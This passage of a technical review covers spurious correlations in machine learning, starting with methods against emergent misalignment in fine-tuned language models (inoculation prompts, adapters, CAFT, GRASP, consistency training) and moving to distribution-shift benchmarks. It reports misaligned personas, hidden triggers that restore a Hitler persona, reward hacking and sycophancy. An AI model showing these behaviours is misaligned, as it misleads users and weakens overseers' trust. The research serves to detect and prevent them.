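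The result for the educational data weakens the original inference about intent, because stating a legitimate purpose should not make the model misaligned if such a purpose fully explained the insecure code. Tan and colleagues found a similar effect with the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", and they interpret the educational requests as a form of inoculation. The effect varies between models, though, and only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers to prompts with the educational cue were misaligned.

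Inoculation also left some surprising triggers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten training runs when tested without a system prompt. With the instruction restored, nearly 100% of answers gave Hitler's name, compared with 31% from models without inoculation. In some runs, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the name back. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, with the name returning only under very similar prompts. The wording therefore matters a great deal, and it is hard to know in advance which wording is safe.

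Training on the model's own answers reduced misalignment in one test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored the prompt, 21.6% of answers were misaligned after training on another model's false answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. The same change didn't help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

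### Removing a concept or moving it to an adapter

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the activations instead of the prompt. Engineers find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation along those directions, so the model has to fit the training data without using the concept. This resembles P-ClArC, which holds the amount of a spurious feature in a classifier's activations constant, but CAFT acts during training. Engineers must already know which concept to remove, and the model may need that concept for the task.

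Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put the unwanted property in a separate set of parameters. Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small addition to it, ΔW, as the product of two thin matrices. They first train one such adapter on data that show only the unwanted property. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data. Because the first adapter already supplies the property, training pushes the second less strongly to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

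In one test, the training data were French translations of reckless advice about extreme sports, and the aim was for the model to learn French without becoming misaligned. The adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, while keeping a similar amount of French. Over nine such tests, the basic method strongly suppressed the unwanted property but kept less of the wanted one than prompting did. Two variants, which let the model adjust the adapter's strength for each input, kept more of both properties. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish how much better the adapters are on average.

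Two narrower advantages of adapters have better support. Adapters worked when a prompt could not elicit the property, as when safety-trained models refused to produce hate speech. They also left fewer triggers than prompting did. Riché and colleagues tested prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or used its keywords. They found no new triggers from the basic adapter method in three tests, although prompting had created triggers in all three. An automated search for harmful conversations didn't find any either. The variants that kept more of the wanted property left somewhat more triggers.

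Riché and colleagues tested whether the adapter's content mattered by replacing it with a random one of the same size, which did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated property somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted properties. The researchers think the model may have learned to show these properties only when that adapter was attached, so some of the apparent suppression in such methods may come from the difference between training and test conditions.

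### GRASP

All these methods require someone to have noticed the unwanted property. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method that does not, called gradient projection of associated spurious patterns (GRASP). It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, and save the update ΔW for each weight matrix.
2. For each matrix, find the unit vectors u and v that make uᵀΔWv as large as possible. Together they give the strongest direction of the update.
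3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At each step, replace the gradient g for each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ, which removes the part along that direction.

For example, if u and v both pick out the first coordinate, step 3 sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The original model keeps whatever it already had along this direction, whereas CAFT removes a concept from the activations altogether. The method requires a second round of fine-tuning.

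The theory assumes that each example's gradient is the sum of a persona part and a task part, and makes three further assumptions:

- The persona part points in the same direction for every example and varies only in size.
- The average task part spreads over r directions of roughly equal strength, because the task has many sub-skills. Insecure code, for instance, includes database flaws and passwords written into the program.
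- The persona part, with average size α, is much larger than the average task part, with size m, and than the sampling noise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reason that the original model already knows much of the task but doesn't expect this persona to accompany it.

They prove that the alignment between the direction GRASP finds and the persona's true direction is then at least

1 − 2m/(α√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Perfect alignment is 1. If α is 5m and r is 25, the bound is 0.92. If α equals m and r is 4, it is 0, which guarantees nothing.

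Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP on the insecure-code task with CAFT and with blocking gradients along a direction found from labelled answers. A high rate of insecure code counts as success because writing such code is the narrow task. The original model's rate was 39.9%.

| Method | Passes through the data | Misaligned among coherent answers | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
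| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, best version | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, blocking the direction during training with GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% and left performance on the narrow task unchanged. Removing the direction from the activations after training reduced misalignment to 0.3% but roughly halved the score on the narrow task.

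The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral posts, so most but not all of the examples shared the slant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the measure of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP brought it down to 0.397. GRASP also improved the quality of the financial advice from 0.77 to 0.99 on a five-point scale. However, the original model scored 1.69, so someone who wanted good advice without political drift would have done better not to fine-tune on these posts.

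These results are promising, but the misalignment scores come from the standard questions, which Dubiński and colleagues showed can be misleading. GRASP also needs tests on prompts that resemble the training data, such as prompts with coding cues.

### Whether the strongest direction is the spurious one

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on the assumption that the persona part of the update is much larger than the rest. In the medical model, the strongest direction accounted for 0.72 of the update's size, averaged over 196 weight matrices. The squared sizes of the separate directions add up to the square of the whole update's size, so the remaining directions had a combined size of about √(1 − 0.72²) = 0.69. Even if the strongest direction contains only the persona, the rest of the update is almost as large.

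They also report that the strongest direction was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next one in the medical model, and 2.8 times in the political one. This is evidence that one direction stands out, but it doesn't show what that direction does. The medical answers also shared a friendly, confident tone, which could produce a similar pattern.

Their main argument is that blocking the direction removed the misalignment but left the task intact, whereas blocking a task direction would have destroyed the task. But a network can learn the same behaviour along other directions. With the labelled direction blocked, misalignment returned on the second pass through the data, and the task could have recovered in the same way under GRASP. Still, the misalignment did not return under GRASP, though the task recovered. Blocking the second-strongest direction, or a random one, would be a useful comparison.

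The theory also treats the final update as a sum of gradients, although gradients change during training. The algorithm always blocks a direction, because every update has a strongest one. When the persona is unsurprising, the algorithm would block some other direction, possibly one the task needs, although Gilligan-Lee and colleagues count it as an advantage that their theorem gives no guarantee in this case. They recommend inspecting the direction and checking for a clear gap in strength, which requires some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

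### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training also needs no label for the unwanted property. It trains a model to give similar outputs for related prompts or repeated attempts, often by fine-tuning it on a selection of its own answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven versions of the method.

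| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on a spurious word in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The sycophancy came from another property shared by every example. The user always proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model confirmed it. The fine-tuned models then confirmed wrong answers too, and consistency training usually made this worse. For the restaurant reviews, consistency training had no overall tendency to help or harm, which is unsurprising because a model can follow a misleading word consistently.

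Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary between outputs and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. In a control experiment, they trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without selecting among several. This reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, though by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and did not increase sycophancy. Selecting the model's most confident answer increased sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its answer increased it by 7.8 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from retraining on the model's own outputs, and the harm from selecting or revising them.

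The harm also depends on the starting model. Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, but the average change was close to zero in the instruction-trained versions. As a separate side effect, scores on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113.

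## Measuring accuracy under distribution shift

Researchers judge most corrections by a model's accuracy on data that differ from its training data. That accuracy depends on both the model and how the data differ, and many differences have little to do with spurious features.

### Kinds of shift

Inputs x and labels y come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors as p(x)p(y | x) or p(y)p(x | y). Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

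| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, p(x) | The labels for given inputs | A new camera takes darker photographs |
| Label | The proportions of the labels, p(y) | The inputs for a given label | Waterbirds fall from half of the photographs to a tenth |
| Concept | The labels for given inputs | Often the inputs | The user decides to count gulls as landbirds |
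| Subpopulation | The proportions of the groups | The inputs within each group | The background matches the bird in 50% of photographs instead of 95% |

Suppose one model classifies birds using only the background and another using only the bird itself. The subpopulation shift in the table cuts the first model's accuracy from 95% to 50% and leaves the second model's unchanged. The label shift affects neither, as long as the background matches the bird equally often for both kinds. Darker photographs may lower both scores, and when the user reclassifies gulls, the model that uses the bird misclassifies them too. So a shift exposes a spurious feature s when it changes p(s | y), the frequency of the feature among examples with the same label. Some subpopulation shifts don't change it, such as a rise in photographs of young birds that leaves the backgrounds as they were.

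These kinds of shift overlap, because how a change is classified depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the change of backgrounds is also a covariate shift, since the bird still determines the label. It is a concept shift for a model that uses only the background, because the proportion of waterbirds among pictures with water falls from 95% to 50% if the two labels are equally common.

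Papers also use different names for types of shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in p(y) and "mechanism shift" for a change in p(x | y). *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a simpler division into diversity shift, where the test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, and correlation shift, where a spurious link changes or reverses.

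A feature that carries no information about the label can also cause problems under shift. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a classifier trained only on people with black hair became less confident when everyone in the test images had grey hair. In a second test, hair colour was correlated with gender in training, and the classifier's answers reversed when that correlation was reversed in the test images.

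### What one score leaves open

If the background matches the bird in a fraction r of the test photographs, a model's overall accuracy is

r · (majority accuracy) + (1 − r) · (minority accuracy).

Suppose a model is right on 98% of majority photographs and 40% of minority ones. If r is the share of majority photographs, its overall accuracy is 95.1% when r is 0.95, 92.2% when r is 0.9, and 69% when r is 0.5. An engineer would hardly notice the shift from 0.95 to 0.9. A fall to about 85% could mean that r has dropped to 0.78, or that a camera producing darker pictures has lowered accuracy by ten points in both groups. Measuring each group's accuracy separately would distinguish the two explanations, as would a conflict or editing test.

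In-distribution accuracy can rise as a model relies more on a spurious feature. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a detector to find trucks and buses, and raised the share of white trucks in the data from 75% to 90%. In-distribution accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but average precision on trucks fell by 21% on a test set where colour was not linked to vehicle type.

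Models with the same in-distribution accuracy can also differ in accuracy under shift. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. In one of their experiments, networks that differed only in their random seed detected eye disease about equally well in ordinary test images. Their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

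The linear model trained on the lake duck shows how this happens. If its weights start at zero, the trained model gives the duck in a wood a score of −0.88. If they start at (−0.15, 0.6), the initial output on the lake duck is still zero and training still raises it to 1, but the duck in a wood gets 0.32, which has the right sign. The training data give no reason to prefer either starting point.

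Some methods try to estimate accuracy under shift from unlabelled test data, for example by using the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the groups differ by a strong spurious correlation. This is probably because a model that relies on the background is just as confident when it misclassifies a duck in a wood as when it correctly classifies a sparrow there. On single categories of images without such a correlation, the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

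### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the condition that, for every model,

Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy),

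where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and a is a constant. With a = 2, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% in-distribution would score about 74%, 79% and 88% under the shift. Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice.

The pattern depends on the test data, however. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule is 85% accurate on the training images and the shape rule is 75% accurate. If colour agreed with the label in 80% of the test images, the colour rule would also be more accurate there, and the line would slope upward. In the actual test set colour agrees in only 10%, so the line slopes downward. The slope changes direction when agreement drops below 75%, which means a spurious link can weaken considerably without breaking the accuracy-on-the-line pattern.

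*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found that in several real datasets, accuracy under shift fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. It argued that earlier studies could have missed this pattern by comparing too narrow a selection of models. If the models are all trained by similar methods, few of them will rely on a more reliable feature that lowers in-distribution accuracy. The paper concludes that choosing models by in-distribution accuracy alone can eventually lead to worse accuracy under shift.

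### Benchmarks that leave the spurious link intact

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows this pattern is therefore misspecified as a test of spurious features. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed it. To build better benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once.

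A network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs could pass such a benchmark, since a better tube detector does better at every hospital that uses tubes. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, recommends choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is a sensible first filter, but a benchmark can lack the pattern without testing spurious features. Underspecification can also weaken the pattern, since models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy can have very different accuracies under shift.

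Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues then looked for reversals hidden inside benchmarks whose overall line rises. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same in-distribution data, and record which test examples each one gets right.
2. Search for a subset of the out-of-distribution examples, of a chosen size, on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
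3. Measure that correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
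| Tissue samples, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over the subset. For Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 over a subset of up to 1,000 pictures. The pictures in that subset tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras. Those left out resembled the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

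The third step makes it unlikely that a search for negative correlations finds them by chance, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The subsets are not just the hardest examples, because the correlation on the most misclassified examples was weak. Mislabelled examples are a more serious alternative explanation, since a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. They could account for some of the small subset in PACS, but hardly for 77% of the X-rays.

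A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. These figures match the sizes of the subsets above, where the criterion was a correlation of −0.3. That correlation indicates a modest tendency for better models to do worse, but it doesn't establish that the best model was the worst.

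### DomainBed and the choice of model

Domain generalisation aims to train a model on several environments, or domains, so that it works in a new one. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), research on it had no common standard for training and evaluation before DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed from seven datasets and compared nine algorithms under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) matched the best results of the specialised methods across all the datasets.

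Differences in accuracy between training methods can be small on Terra Incognita. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists average accuracies over four camera locations of 50.5% for IRM, 52.4% for group DRO and 54.4% for Mixup, which trains on blends of images. ERM had a published score of 53.0%, but scored 48.6% when the paper's researchers ran it. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the specialised methods.

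Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that an algorithm is incomplete unless its developers say how to choose among the models it produces. In Colored MNIST, an engineer who chooses by accuracy on held-back images from the training environments will prefer a model that uses colour to one that uses shape. If she chooses by accuracy on images from the test environment, she will prefer the model that uses shape. But those images reveal which feature is spurious, which the method was supposed to work out without them. Someone who deploys a model in an unknown environment has no such images, so she should expect lower accuracy than the published score.

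Chance also inflates the highest score, even when the validation groups are not tiny. If 20 settings produce equally good models and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The engineer can avoid this bias by measuring the chosen model again on new images.

Later evaluations agree with DomainBed on ordinary benchmarks. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) chose its models using validation data from the test domain and tried 20 settings for each method. Even with this advantage, IRM and risk extrapolation did poorly on the real datasets, while ERM was still a strong baseline. Pretraining doesn't remove the problem of spurious features either. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues included pretrained models in their collection and still found the hidden reversals.

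The comparison looks different when a spurious link changes strongly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that also receive unlabelled examples from the test domain. On Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, most existing methods generalised poorly and some did worse than ERM. Several of these methods make the overall distribution of features similar across domains, which in Waterbirds can align the backgrounds instead of the birds. The paper's own method improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but by only 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

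*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that the difference comes from the type of shift. In datasets like Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, which favours specialised methods. The shifts in DomainBed's other datasets are subtler and involve many features at once. But even on a version of Colored MNIST, the paper found only a small advantage for IRM, which scored 72.0% to ERM's 69.0% with 500 training examples and 91.0% to ERM's 90.0% with 2,000.

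Average accuracy across test domains can hide a failure in one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that on Colored MNIST the standard methods failed only in the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed. Adding a training domain with 70% agreement between colour and label left the worst result far from the median. Adding one with 20% agreement brought the two much closer, because the training data then included an example of the reversed link.

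### Web-scale training

CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, does far better on unusual images than earlier networks trained on ImageNet. Its training images came from the web, so they may have included many like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this explains its advantage by retraining CLIP without such images.

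"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" tested CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the objects in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on sketches with near-duplicates in its training data, and about 35% on those without similar images. For each sketch, the researchers measured its similarity to the nearest image in ImageNet, then removed every image from CLIP's web training data that was more similar to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. When CLIP was retrained on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. A typical ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score roughly 14%, so the most similar images explain only about 15% of CLIP's advantage.

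But this procedure only removed training images that resembled individual test images. If the test set had a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other things. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that at least 6.4% of an earlier reduced training set, or about 12 million images, were still renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

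They therefore removed images by style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise natural images and renditions, and used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million natural images. CLIP trained on this set did noticeably worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that much of its earlier success came from having renditions in its training data. The result may understate the effect, because they set the classifier's threshold for 98% precision, so about a million of the 57 million images could still be something other than natural images.

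The two results are compatible. CLIP can apparently recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, but it needs some sketches in its training data. Web-scale training thus seems to have helped more by adding sketches to the training data than by teaching the network to cope with new styles. This still helps anyone whose own images are of a kind common on the web. A web-scale training set probably contains ducks in woods, too. But a high score on sketches is weak evidence of how well the network will handle kinds of images that the web lacks, such as scans from a new medical device.

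### Procedurally generated questions

Developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot sort it in this way. One alternative is procedural generation, in which a program writes new test questions that no model can have memorised. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLADDER, a widely used program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and found that its questions contain shortcuts. One type of question gives several probabilities and asks whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, and comparing the first two nearly always gives the answer. In another type, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation.

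They generated 9,866 questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length and the order of the probabilities. It scored 87%. They then deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what. These parts are formally necessary, but five leading language models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points without them. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Finally, they used CounterBench, an independent set of similar questions.

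| | CLADDER, all questions | CLADDER, deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |

Clarke and colleagues show convincingly that a high score on CLADDER is not enough to establish causal reasoning. They conclude that the language models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data, but this explanation is less secure. The forest scored at chance on deterministic counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened under fixed rules if something had been different. Its surface patterns therefore cannot explain the 94% from GPT-5.5 with reasoning, though other patterns might.

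The models may be able to guess the usual causes from the story, so the small effect of deleting the causal description doesn't show that they ignored it. The removal tests on images have the same limitation.

The CounterBench results are evidence against general causal reasoning in the language models, but the models were probably not using the forest's patterns either, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge, because those patterns transferred to CounterBench and the models' skill did not. Oddly, every untuned model scored about 50%, regardless of its size and whether it used reasoning. The prompt and the answer key should be checked in case either contributed. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping such programs private, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same public data.

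### Small groups

A well-chosen test still gives only an estimate, and minority groups are often small. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 minority photographs correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. The result is therefore 80% plus or minus about 8 points, or roughly 72% to 88%. If another model scores 86% on a separate set of 100, the difference is 6 points with an interval of about 10 either way, so it could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same photographs usually makes the comparison more precise. Reducing the interval for one model to 2 points either way would take about 1,500 photographs.

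The rarest type of question in Clarke and colleagues' study had only 74 examples. Its intervals ranged from ±5.5 to ±11 points, compared with at most ±1 point for all questions together.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate a model's true accuracy on its worst group, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test photographs, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 76% on average. Retraining the model adds variation beyond this sampling error. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* reports an uncertainty of 5.8 points in ERM's accuracy at one of the four camera locations in Terra Incognita.
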